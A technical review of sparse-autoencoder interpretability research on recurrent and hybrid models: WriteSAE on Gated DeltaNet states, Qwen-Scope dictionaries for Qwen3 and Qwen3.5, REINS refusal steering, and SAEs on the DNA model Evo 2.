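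oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

I is the identity matrix. The last term of the update, the write, contains the outer product kₜ vₜᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the key times the j-th number of the value. Every row is a multiple of vₜ, so the matrix has rank one. The term in brackets erases part of the value already stored under the key, and αₜ shrinks the whole state.

Suppose the state has the rows (4, 0) and (1, 2). The key (1, 0) selects the first row and (0, 1) the second. A new token has the key (1, 0), the value (2, 6), a decay of 0.9 and a write strength of 0.5.

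1. The erasure halves the first row, which leaves (2, 0) and (1, 2).
2. The decay multiplies both rows by 0.9, which gives (1.8, 0) and (0.9, 1.8).
3. The write adds 0.5 · (2, 6) = (1, 3) to the first row, so the new state is (2.8, 3) and (0.9, 1.8).

A query of (1, 0) now returns (2.8, 3), a blend of the old and new values. A query of (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with both keys, so it returns a mix of their values, 0.6 · (2.8, 3) + 0.8 · (0.9, 1.8) = (2.4, 3.24).

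A head with 128-dimensional keys has room for only 128 perpendicular keys, so many associations have to overlap in a long text. Yang and colleagues describe a saturated state as a superposition of many pieces of information. The decay determines how many old writes still matter. At a constant decay factor of 0.9, a write loses 90% of its strength in 22 tokens, while at 0.99 this takes about 230. The state can therefore be close to a single write or a blend of hundreds, and it is much safer to assume that it is a sum of a few features when it is close to a single write.

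### Matrix-shaped features

The simplest way to train a dictionary on the state is to flatten the matrix into a vector of 16,384 numbers and use an ordinary SAE. Each feature is then an arbitrary matrix, which may itself blend many writes. Young instead requires each feature to have the same shape as a write, an outer product of two vectors:

Fᵢ = κᵢ νᵢᵀ

Here κᵢ is the key side of the feature and νᵢ is the value side. Each feature takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384. The SAE keeps the 32 strongest features and reconstructs the state as their weighted sum plus the average state.

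The restriction raises reconstruction error only slightly where one direction dominates the state. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the error was 8% higher than a flat SAE's in layer 1 and 4% higher in layer 9. In layer 17, where the state is spread across more directions, it was 75% higher.

Young trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 features for each head, on about 5 million states from web text. In the main dictionary, for head 4 of layer 9, only 316 features were ever active on held-out text. An SAE of the same size on an attention layer's output in the same model had 1,875 active features, so the low number is probably due in part to the recurrent state itself.

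Of the 316 features, 222 resembled the model's own writes at the tokens where they were active, with a median cosine similarity of 0.26. Young calls these features "registers" and calls the other 94, whose median similarity was close to zero, "bundles". A similarity of 0.26 is far above chance for matrices of this size but still low. Even when optimally scaled, such a feature accounts for only 0.26², or about 7%, of the write's squared norm.

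The low similarity is less surprising given that Young trained the dictionary, despite the name WriteSAE, to reconstruct the whole state rather than individual writes. The state is a blend of past writes, so a feature that helps describe it need not resemble any one of them.

### The replacement test

To test whether the features affect the model's predictions, Young removed the model's write βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ from the state at a given token, inserted the strongest active feature in its place at that feature's own strength, and let the model continue. Young measured the effect as the KL divergence between the resulting next-token distribution and the original one, then repeated the run twice, once with the write deleted but not replaced and once with a random feature inserted at the same strength.

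| Model and layer | Positions | Median KL, feature | Median KL, deletion | Median KL, random | Feature beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

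Across the three Qwen layers, the feature did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. All of these positions are in head 4, and those in layer 9 involve only eight features. A broader test in layer 9 covered 87 features, which did less damage than deletion 89.8% of the time on average. Individual features ranged from 61% to 100%. The other heads in that layer scored between 83% and 93%, so the result does not depend on the choice of head.

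### What beating deletion does and does not prove

The win rate counts how often the feature did better than deletion, not how much of the write's effect it preserved. Judging roughly from the medians, the feature did 27% less damage than deletion in layer 1, 63% less in layer 9, 29% less in layer 17, and 40% less in Mamba-2. In the broader layer 9 test, inserting a typical register still changed the model's most likely next token at 42% of positions, compared with 70% for deletion.

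At 89.5% of positions in Qwen, the feature ranked ahead of deletion and deletion ranked ahead of a random feature, but a feature that only slightly resembles the write could produce this ordering. If the write has size 1 and its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.26, replacing the write with the feature at strength a leaves a squared distance of 1 − 0.52a + a² from the original write. Deletion leaves 1, so the feature is closer at any strength between 0 and 0.52, though even the best strength, 0.26, leaves 0.93. A random feature is nearly perpendicular to the write, so it leaves about 1 + a², which is worse than deletion.

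However, resemblance doesn't seem to be the main explanation. In the broader test, Young found that bundles won 89.0% of the time and registers 91.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Features with a negative similarity to the write won at 91.5% of positions, even though they should do worse than deletion by the distance argument. KL need not follow matrix distance exactly, but if the features worked by copying the write, the closest copies should have won clearly more often.

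Part of the answer may be that Young's deletion removes the new value a token writes but doesn't restore the part of the old value that Gated DeltaNet erases first. In the example above, this leaves (1.8, 0) in the first row. A query then gets neither the updated value, (2.8, 3), nor the (3.6, 0) that would remain if the token had only let the state decay. An active feature describes something already in the state, so inserting it might restore some of what was erased. A control that skips both the erasure and the write would test this. Erasure can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba-2 has no erasure step and its win rates were also unrelated to similarity.

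The ordinary flat SAE did just as well on Qwen. Young took the flat SAE's reconstruction of the state, kept the single outer product that best approximates it, and scaled that to the size of the write. In layer 9, the result beat deletion 91.4% of the time, against 91.3% for the matrix-shaped features. In a smaller test on Mamba-2, the matrix-shaped features did better, beating deletion 82.9% of the time against 76.3% for the flat SAE. Because one direction dominates the state in layer 9, taking the best outer product directly from the state might work as well, without any SAE. Young does not report that baseline, so the Qwen result may be due more to the structure of the state than to the dictionary.

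The reported effect sizes also leave it unclear whether these writes matter a great deal to the model or hardly at all. A median KL of 1 to 3 nats is very large for one write in one head. Yet when Young deleted the writes wherever a register was active in 20 passages, the model's loss rose by only 0.005 bits per token. The paper also gives median KL values of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual registers, without explaining why they are about a thousand times smaller than the pooled figure for the same layer.

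### A formula for the effect on the output

Young also derived a formula for how a feature inserted at one token changes the logit of a candidate word later on. Suppose we add a small matrix ε κᵢ νᵢᵀ to the state at token t₀ and compare the edited run with the original. Within this layer, both runs make the same later writes, so these cancel in the difference. The added matrix then shrinks with each decay and loses a further part whenever a later key overlaps with κᵢ. If that overlap is small, the change in the logit is approximately

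Δℓ ≈ ε · G · (κᵢ · qₜ) · (νᵢ · u)

Here G is the product of the decays between t₀ and t, and u is the direction in a head's output that raises the word's logit. The dot product of the key side κᵢ with the query determines whether the later token retrieves the feature. The dot product of the value side νᵢ with the output direction u determines which words the retrieved feature promotes. With decays of 0.9 and 0.8, a query product of 0.5, an output product of 2 and ε = 1, the logit rises by 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.5 · 2 = 0.72.

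Young's formula swaps the two sides of a feature, apparently because it mixes two conventions. Yang and colleagues write the outer product as vₜ kₜᵀ and read the state as Sₜ qₜ. Young writes the product as kₜ vₜᵀ but keeps the same read. *Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) also puts the key first, but uses the transposed read given above. Both sides have 128 numbers, so code with the wrong assignment would still run. The mistake could be only in the notation, or it could affect the measurements.

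The reported median R² was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Young says in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, G was fitted separately for each combination of prompt, feature and word. The two dot products can then add little to the prediction, so the 0.98 may mainly show that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the edit. The fit also holds only for the top few words, and by the fiftieth R² had fallen to about 0.05.

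The formula did less well in a separate experiment, in which Young used it to choose what to write. It correctly predicted whether a word would become more or less likely in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but it predicted the size of the change poorly (R² = −0.06). The formula also failed on two other models, with an R² of −0.07 on Mamba-2 and −0.05 on Qwen3.5-4B.

### Steering through the state

Young used the formula to steer text generation. For each target word, Young computed the direction that should raise the word's logit and wrote that direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of a normal write. The model then generated 20 tokens. Target words that the unedited model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in 100% of the 300 continuations, up from 33.3%.

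That result covers a narrow set of cases. The 300 trials come from 30 prompts and five positions, which leaves only about two target words per prompt. Words from the other three target groups, which did not fit the context, never appeared. Across all four groups, the rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. Doubling the size of the edit lowered it to 16.7%, and the same edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

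Young describes this as the first known case of steering through the state of such a layer, but Paulo, Marshall and Belrose had already steered RWKV this way in 2024. Young also computed the steering directions from the model's output weights, so the edit would work equally well without an SAE and isn't evidence for the dictionary.

Two other experiments did use learned features. Removing one, feature 412, at 150 positions where it was active lowered the probability of the word most associated with it by a median of 11%. But that word ranked around 68,000th in the model's predictions, so the change would almost never affect the generated text. Inserting the feature where it was normally inactive had no significant effect.

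In the second experiment, Young amplified features in Qwen3.5-4B that were most active at the ends of sentences, and the number of line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. Amplifying random features twice as strongly raised it to 19.0, so the effect depends on which features are amplified. Still, amplifying end-of-sentence features would more naturally add line breaks than remove them. When Young amplified features for proper nouns in a different layer, the share of capitalised words did not change.

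### How far the features are interpretable

Young gives three main examples of readable features. One is active on punctuation next to the numerals in lists, one on pieces of names that the text has just introduced, and one on the continuation of factual statements. These descriptions come from the passages where each feature was most active. Young did not test whether a description predicts activity on new text, as Cunningham and colleagues did, or have anyone rate features blind, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for transcoders. We can't infer what share of the dictionary is readable from three selected examples out of 316.

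A state feature is also harder to interpret from examples than a residual-stream feature. The state carries over from token to token, so a feature can be active at one token because of something the model stored much earlier. A feature that is active on a comma might represent the comma, the clause before it or the language of the whole document. A list of the tokens where the feature is most active does not show which of these it represents.

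One of Young's encoders could be used to separate them. It computes a feature's strength as aᵢ = κᵢᵀ S νᵢ, where κᵢ and νᵢ are vectors specific to that feature, so the strength is linear in the state S. Since the state is a sum of decayed and partly erased writes, one could divide the strength exactly among the tokens that made those writes. A feature for the document's language should draw on many tokens, and a feature for a comma on just one. Young does not report such an analysis, or any search for the language and persona information that other researchers found in the state of Qwen3.5-4B.

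### Failures on other models and seeds

The replacement test failed on the larger Qwen3.5-4B. For head 8 of layer 12, Young's features beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, which is about chance. This result covers only one head, so the method may work elsewhere in the model. However, it contradicts an appendix, which states that the win rate stays above 89% across the Qwen models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the paper reports only the features' similarity to writes.

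Young argues that the 4B dictionary was not undertrained, because its reconstruction error was only a quarter of that in the 0.8B model. On this view, reconstructing the state and replacing a write become separate goals as models grow, and a better training objective would reward features for matching writes. But the comparison is weak evidence because it uses raw squared errors, which depend on how large the numbers in a head's state are. The 0.8B head also had the highest error among the heads reported for its layer, about three times the average, and the 4B error is unremarkable compared with that average.

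DeltaNet, which preceded Gated DeltaNet and lacks its decay, gives clearer evidence that features can closely resemble a model's writes without being good replacements for them. In one of its heads, six features matched the writes almost perfectly, with a median similarity of 0.997. Yet replacing the writes with these features beat deleting them at only 48.3% of 395 positions. Young explains that without decay the state accumulates every past write, so one more or less hardly matters. The median KL after deletion was only 0.00023, which supports this explanation and means there was little damage for a replacement to prevent.

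The test also failed on RWKV-7. Features beat deletion at 45.3% of 6,591 positions, and the flat SAE did no better, at 47.8%. The positive results therefore come from several heads of one small Qwen model and one head of a small Mamba-2.

Different seeds produced similar numbers of registers and bundles, but fewer than 1% of individual features recurred. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% recurred in an ordinary SAE, but Young's criterion is stricter. The similarity between two outer products is the product of the similarities of their key and value sides, so two features that agree at 0.9 on each side have a similarity of only 0.81, below Young's threshold of 0.9. Even so, one can't treat a particular feature, such as the one for list punctuation, as an established part of how Qwen works.

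### Does the shape of the write matter?

Young attributes the differences between architectures to the shape of their writes. In Young's account, Gated DeltaNet writes rank-one matrices, RWKV-7 writes rank-two matrices, and Mamba-2 and gated linear attention update a diagonal state. Matrix-shaped features should therefore match writes best in Gated DeltaNet, less well in RWKV-7, and worst in Mamba-2, and Young found this order.

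This description of Mamba-2 is wrong. The original paper, *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), restricts the decay, not the write, to a diagonal form, reducing it to one number times the identity matrix. The write is the outer product of Bₜ, which acts as the key, and the input xₜ, which acts as the value. If Bₜ is (1, 2) and xₜ is (3, 1), the write has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), which is not a diagonal matrix because the off-diagonal entries, 1 and 6, are not zero.

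Other researchers describe the update the same way. *ReplaySSM* (2026) gives Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet the same outer-product form, except that Gated DeltaNet first subtracts part of the old value from the new one. According to *SinkState* (2026), the variants after Mamba-2 changed how the state forgets but kept the rank-one write. The algorithm in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023) also adds outer products of keys and values, and only its decay acts separately on each key dimension.

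Write rank therefore can't explain the differences among these models, because it is the same in all of them.

| Model | Young's description of the write | Rank of the write | Median similarity of registers to writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet-1.3B, four dictionaries | outer product | one | 0.21 to 0.997 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | outer product | one | 0.262 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | outer product | one | 0.152 |
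| Gated linear attention, 1.3B | diagonal or scalar-gated | one | 0.110 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | outer product | one | 0.085 |
| Mamba-2-370M | diagonal or scalar-gated | one | 0.058 |

The similarity also varies widely within a single architecture. It falls by two thirds from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, which scores lower than gated linear attention. The DeltaNet dictionaries differ in layer and in the number of active features, and their scores span a wider range than those of all the other models combined. Differences in decay, erasure, model size or SAE training could each account for the ranking. Isolating the write rule's effect would require training otherwise identical models with different rules. *Gated DeltaNet-2*, which controls erasing and writing separately instead of with one shared number, would be a natural candidate.

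The error also makes the 88.1% result on Mamba-2 hard to interpret. Young describes replacing a write, diag(Bₜ) · xₜ, with a diagonal feature. But Bₜ has 128 numbers and each head's input has 64, so that product isn't defined. Elsewhere in the paper, the same state is a 128-by-64 matrix and the random control is an outer product. If the code replaced the full outer product, the result is good evidence that the test works beyond Gated DeltaNet. If it replaced only part of the write, "deletion" means something different in the two models and their percentages aren't comparable.

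The narrower idea that features should have the same shape as writes may still be sound, since rank-two features worked no better than rank-one features in Qwen3.5-0.8B. But the flat SAE scored equally well there, which suggests that the shape constraint isn't responsible for the success. The constraint's clearest advantage was on Mamba-2, whose write the paper describes incorrectly.

### Other work on the recurrent state

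No one appears to have published a replication of WriteSAE, or any other sparse dictionary for a language model's recurrent state. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of autoencoder in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*. They trained one Mamba model to reconstruct a text from another's recurrent and convolution states, then checked which types of words and passages the reconstructions got wrong. This method can reveal what Mamba tends to forget, but it does not break the state into features.

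The open-source library *recurrentlens* trains SAEs on Mamba. By default, it attaches them to a block's output projection, not to the recurrent state. Its documentation lists three planned dictionaries for Mamba-130M and no finished ones.

A more direct approach would be to train two ordinary SAEs on the writes themselves, one on the keys and one on the values. In Gated DeltaNet, a key, a value and a write strength fully determine each write. Each SAE would train on 128-dimensional vectors, each from a single token, which is the setting where SAEs have done best. The value features would describe what a token stores, and the key features would describe how later tokens can find it. The update equation gives exactly how much of each write remains at any later point.

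This approach would also suit models with much larger states. In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, Cabannes and colleagues expanded the state from 614,000 numbers to 553 million by letting each head write to only 64 slots per token. A flat SAE would be impractical at that size, but each write would still consist of one value vector and a short list of slots.

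## Qwen's dictionaries for hybrid models

Young had to train new dictionaries to study the recurrent state of the Qwen3.5 hybrids, but ready-made ones exist for the residual stream. The Qwen team at Alibaba, which develops the models, released these dictionaries in May 2026 and describes them in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The team used the same training pipeline for Qwen3, which has attention in every layer, and Qwen3.5, where three layers in four are recurrent. The dictionaries therefore allow a nearly controlled comparison of SAEs on transformers and hybrids, at a much larger scale than the Mamba studies. The team did not make this comparison, and every application for which they name a model used Qwen3. The best evidence that SAE features are useful in a hybrid comes from an outside group that trained its own SAEs.

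### The layer pattern and the scope of the release

Qwen's documentation confirms that the 40 layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B are ten repeats of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, and that the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B are sixteen repeats of the same pattern. Each layer also has a feed-forward part. In the 35B model this is a mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each token through 8 of 256 small networks plus one that all tokens share.

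Both the recurrent and the attention layers matter to these models. In the experiments described earlier, exact retrieval failed without the first recurrent layers, and it also failed without the attention cache.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Residual stream size | Features per SAE | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 28 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18 | 6 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
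| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 36 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 8 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 0 | 48 | 2,048 | 32K / 128K | 50 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (MoE) | 30 | 10 | 2,048 | 32K / 128K | 50 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 16 | 5,120 | 80K | 50 or 100 |

The counts for the 2B and 9B models assume the same three-to-one pattern. The team trained two SAEs on the residual stream after every layer of all seven models, for a total of 544 SAEs in 14 groups. Of these SAEs, 320 are for Qwen3.5 models, and 240 of those follow a recurrent layer.

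All the SAEs use Top-k, and the team trained them on samples of Qwen's internal pretraining data. To prevent dead features, they added the loss term that Gao and colleagues introduced for GPT-4. They report that almost all the SAEs have a negligible number of dead features, apparently including those for the hybrids. This is mildly encouraging, because most features in Young's main dictionary for the recurrent state were never active on new text. A hybrid's residual stream seems easier to work with than its recurrent state.

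The first six rows of the table form three pairs, each with a transformer and a hybrid. The models in each pair have similar parameter counts, and their SAEs have the same width and sparsity. But the models differ in more than their recurrent layers, because Qwen trained Qwen3.5 on images as well as text, gave it a larger vocabulary, and added a gate to its attention layers. The different vocabularies rule out the simplest version of Wang and colleagues' method, which compares two features' activity token by token. One would have to compare activity over words or whole passages instead.

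### Which models the applications used

Most of *Qwen-Scope* is about practical uses of the dictionaries. The team present six, and the table sorts them by the models involved.

| Application | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Qwen3, size not stated | Suppressing a Chinese-language feature stopped Chinese text from appearing in an English answer |
| Benchmark analysis | not stated | A redundancy score based on features had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with one based on model rankings |
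| Toxicity classification | Qwen3-1.7B and 8B | F1 score above 0.90 on English |
| Data synthesis | Qwen3-8B | Safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 72.00% for untargeted synthetic data |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen3, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 | Unintended Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% of answers in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B | Endless repetition fell much faster than with ordinary training |

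There are therefore no Qwen3.5 results to report. The benchmark analysis might have used a Qwen3.5 dictionary, but the team do not name the model that supplied the features. The other five applications show that SAE features can be useful in transformers, which is not in dispute, but they provide little evidence about whether the dictionaries for the hybrids work well.

Toxicity classification would be the easiest of the six to repeat on a hybrid. For each feature, the team computed the share of toxic texts in which it was active at least once, minus the same share for clean texts. A feature that is active in 60% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones scores 0.55. They kept up to ten of the highest-scoring features in a layer and, without further training, labelled a new text toxic if any of them was active anywhere in it. With a tenth of the original 4,000 examples per language, the classifier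 kept about 99% of its full performance. Running the same procedure on Qwen3.5-2B and 9B would show whether their features separate toxic from clean text as well as those of Qwen3-1.7B and 8B.

The fine-tuning application would be a harder and probably more informative test. It targets a rare failure in which a model switches to the wrong language mid-answer. The team found that the relevant language feature grows stronger over the tokens before the switch, and that subtracting its direction from the residual stream just before the switch makes the switch less likely. They then added a penalty on such features to the training loss. The benefit varied by model. In Qwen3-8B, the share of answers with unintended Chinese fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%.

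The experiments on Qwen3.5-4B showed that some of the information about language in a hybrid is in the recurrent state. A penalty on the residual stream might still work, since the state can affect the output only through the stream. But the state could keep reintroducing the language at later tokens, and nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

### Steering Qwen3.5 towards refusal

Ding, Xu and colleagues (*REINS*, 2026) tested SAE features in Qwen3.5. They trained their own SAEs on the residual stream after every layer of Qwen3.5-4B-Base and 2B-Base. The public weights, *REINS-SAE*, have 20,480 features per layer for the 4B model, which Qwen-Scope does not cover.

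The researchers wanted the models to refuse harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as a question about money laundering presented as a request for advice on crowdfunding a film. Their method changes two groups of features while the model generates its answer.

To find features that support the harmful answer, the method first lets the model begin answering without steering. It estimates each feature's contribution to this opening by multiplying the feature's strength by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that feature. It then sets the features with the largest contributions to zero at every token of the new answer.

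The features that support refusal are the same for every prompt. Ding and colleagues scored each candidate by

Δ = μ_refusal − max(μ_neutral, μ_harmful)

where each μ is the feature's average strength on one kind of answer. A feature that averages 3.0 on refusals, 0.5 on neutral answers and 1.0 on harmful ones gets a score of 2.0. Subtracting the larger of the two averages removes features that are active in any answer at all. The method adds the selected features in proportion to their scores, but only over the first tokens of the answer.

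| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Harmful answers | Refusals | Degenerate text | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| CorrSteer-A, an earlier SAE method | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 46.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| REINS, only on prompts that look harmful | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% |

In the random-feature control row, editing arbitrary features did almost nothing, so the effect depends on which features the researchers chose. Steering every prompt lowered general ability, as measured by MMLU-Pro. The method in the last row avoids most of that loss with a gate, which compares a prompt's average feature activity with a pattern typical of harmful prompts and steers the model only if the two are similar enough.

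Ding and colleagues also examined the 25 features the method suppressed most often in the 4B model and judged that 23 concerned harmful content. In their money-laundering example, however, the suppressed features included one for obtaining drugs and one for looking up private addresses. The researchers take this as a sign that the features capture harmful assistance in general, not particular keywords. It could also mean that the descriptions are too narrow, or that the method selects crime-related features without much precision.

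The 90.3% starting point overstates how badly the model behaves in general, because the researchers built the benchmark by testing prompts on this same model and revising those that failed to produce harmful answers. On three older benchmarks, the unsteered model answered harmfully about half the time, and REINS still produced few harmful answers and many refusals. These are also base models, which haven't been trained to respond to users, so it is unsurprising that they rarely refuse before steering.

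All the methods in the main comparison use SAEs, so the results do not show that a dictionary is better than a simple steering vector. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose found that such a vector had little or no effect on refusal in Mamba, but they used a different model and different prompts. The method's success is good evidence that SAE features give causal control over a hybrid's behaviour. But because the method selects features from all layers together, the results do not show whether features found after recurrent layers are as useful as those found after attention layers.

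### Extreme activations in the Qwen3 models

The Qwen team filtered out some activation vectors that were so large they destabilised training. These outliers appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a sequence. This difference between models may be related to architecture.

Neither of those models is a hybrid, which suggests that the hybrids have fewer outliers. But the team also doesn't name Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has attention in every layer, and gives no counts and no threshold for the filter. If the hybrids do have fewer outliers, the reason could be their recurrent layers or the gate that Qwen added to the attention layers of Qwen3.5.

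The outliers have a large effect on reconstruction scores. Delisle and Tan tested Qwen-Scope's SAEs for three layers of Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia text, first on all tokens and then without tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length. The filter removed only 0.8% of tokens, or about one per 128-token passage, which is consistent with the Qwen team's remark about first tokens.

| Layer of Qwen3-8B | Variance unexplained, all tokens | Variance unexplained, without outliers |
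|---|---|---|
| 7 | 102% | 24% |
| 18 | 23% | 33% |
| 30 | 7% | 28% |

These figures are for 50 active features. At layer 7, the outliers make a reasonable dictionary score worse than one that always predicts the average vector. At layer 30, they inflate the dictionary's score, as they did with Delisle and Tan's own SAEs. If the hybrids do have fewer outliers, comparing raw scores between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B could favour either model for reasons unrelated to how well the SAEs describe ordinary text.

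### What Qwen-Scope leaves out

*Qwen-Scope* contains no reconstruction scores for either model family, so readers cannot tell whether the hybrid dictionaries are better or worse than the others. It also does not compare SAEs trained after recurrent layers with those trained after attention layers. Because every SAE reconstructs the residual stream, the release does not show what a Gated DeltaNet layer has stored but not yet read out.

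Qwen-Scope also relies on proprietary training data, according to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a set of SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. This is a limitation because outsiders cannot measure a seed ceiling by retraining a dictionary on the same text. Comparing the two SAEs that Qwen released for each layer is a poor substitute, since they differ in the number of active features and, in the MoE models, also in width.

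No outside group appears to have published work with Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for Qwen3.5. Delisle and Tan used the Qwen3-8B dictionaries, as did *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), which studies how multiple-choice questions affect medical advice from language models and reports a reconstruction error of about 34% at layer 31.

Individual developers have posted a few other SAEs for Qwen hybrids, with less documentation. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* covers the residual stream after a single layer and mentions an earlier SAE for the output of one MLP in Qwen3.5-9B. *Qwen3.6-27B Full-Stack TopK SAEs* covers 14 layers of a later hybrid. With 128 active features, the variance explained falls from 66% at layer 15 to 59% at layer 27. The listed layers are four apart (11, 15, 19 and so on). If Qwen3.6 has the same layer pattern as Qwen3.5, all of them are attention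 layers, so this set cannot show a difference between the two kinds of layer either.

### A comparison the public weights allow

Qwen-Scope includes dictionaries for the layers that the smaller sets lack. *SAE Res Qwen3.5 9B Base W64K L0 50*, which documents one group of these dictionaries, lists a separate file for each of the model's 32 layers and gives code for extracting feature activations. The *qwen3.5-27b* page shows that Decode Research's SAE software can also load the 27B model's dictionaries layer by layer.

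A simple test would use reconstruction. Let Fₗ be the share of variance that the SAE after layer l leaves unexplained, measured without outliers. This share changes with depth in any model, so it would be misleading to average over all the recurrent layers and all the attention layers. It is better to compare each attention layer with the recurrent layers on either side of it:

dₗ = Fₗ − ½ (Fₗ₋₁ + Fₗ₊₁)

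If the SAEs after three successive layers leave 24%, 29% and 26% unexplained, and the middle layer is an attention layer, then d is 29 minus the average of 24 and 26, or 4 percentage points. The last layer of each model is an attention layer with no layer after it, so d can be calculated for only seven attention layers in Qwen3.5-9B and 36 across the four hybrids. The same calculation on every fourth layer of Qwen3-8B, whose layers are all of one kind, would show how large d can be by chance.

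Even if d were close to zero, the two kinds of layer might still produce different features, because both SAEs are applied to much the same mixture of layer outputs. One more layer changes the composition of the residual stream only slightly. After the 17th layer of Qwen3.5-9B, which is recurrent, the stream contains contributions from 13 recurrent and 4 attention layers. After the 20th, which is an attention layer, it contains contributions from 15 recurrent and 5 attention layers.

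Skipping only the recurrent or attention part of one layer would give a more direct answer. One could run the model with and without that part and encode both results with the layer's SAE. Features that disappear when the part is skipped depend on what it added. Shortening the text before each token would show how much earlier context those features need. If recurrent layers mainly supply language and style while attention layers supply particular facts, as the experiments on Qwen3.5-4B suggest, the features that depend on recurrent layers should be quite different from those that depend on attention layers.

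It would be cleaner to have SAEs trained on the output of each Gated DeltaNet layer before it joins the residual stream, though these would still reveal only what each layer reads out of the recurrent state, not what the state contains. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* includes the transformer counterpart, with dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs of Qwen3, but Qwen-Scope has nothing similar for Qwen3.5.

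## Biological features in the DNA model Evo 2

Evo 2 is a hybrid like Qwen's, but it combines attention with convolutions rather than recurrent layers, and it processes DNA rather than text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the model to predict the next nucleotide (A, C, G or T) in genomes from bacteria to humans. The non-profit Arc Institute led the project, and the interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on the model.

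DNA is especially useful for testing SAEs because biologists have already marked where genes and other elements lie in many genomes, so researchers can compare a feature with labels made independently of it. Several of Evo 2's features match these labels. It is much less clear whether one can infer anything about convolution from these matches, because Evo 2 also has attention layers and nobody appears to have published SAEs for a comparable transformer.

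### How a Hyena operator moves information

Evo 2's architecture, StripedHyena 2, builds on an operator from *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), which reports the first convolutional model without attention to match GPT's quality on text, using 20% less compute. At each token the operator computes a query, a key and a value, as attention does, and passes each through a short convolution. It then combines them separately in every channel:

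yₜ = qₜ · Σⱼ hₜ₋ⱼ kⱼ vⱼ

The sum runs over all tokens j up to t, and h is the inner filter, a list of learned weights. A final projection mixes the channels.

Suppose the filter is (1, 0.5, 0.25) and three tokens have keys 1, 0 and 2 and values 3, 5 and 1. The products of keys and values are 3, 0 and 2. At the third token the sum is 1 · 2 + 0.5 · 0 + 0.25 · 3 = 2.75, and multiplying it by a query of 2 gives an output of 5.5. The second token contributes nothing because its key is zero, so the operator can exclude some inputs. But the filter weight depends only on distance. The first token gets a weight of 0.25 because it is two steps back, regardless of its content, while attention could give it a large weight if it matched the query.

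*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses three versions of the operator, with inner filters of different lengths.

| Operator | Length of inner filter | Intended role |
|---|---|---|
| Hyena-SE | 7 tokens | Recall of short local patterns |
| Hyena-MR | 128 tokens | Patterns across hundreds of tokens |
| Hyena-LI | The whole sequence | Information from any distance |

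The 7-billion-parameter model repeats these three in turn and uses attention in five of its 32 layers. Hyena-LI is close to a state-space model because its filter is a sum of exponentials, so it can run as a recurrence. If the filter in the example halves at every step, the state follows sₜ = 0.5 sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜ and takes the values 3, 1.5 and 2.75, ending at the same sum as before. What is written to the state and read from it depends on the input, but the decay is fixed, whereas Mamba can change its decay at every token.

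### The dictionary after layer 26

In *Interpreting Evo 2* (February 2025), Goodfire reports training SAEs after several layers of the 7B model, including both attention and convolutional layers. It focused on layer 26, a Hyena-MR layer, because that layer had the most interesting biological features "on an initial inspection". This informal judgement, made without published scores, is the closest the project came to comparing the two kinds of layer. The comparison is also between residual streams that differ only in which layer came last.

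Layer 26 is late in the model. Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 needs few layers to turn a recognised pattern into a prediction because it has far fewer possible tokens than a language model, which has many thousands.

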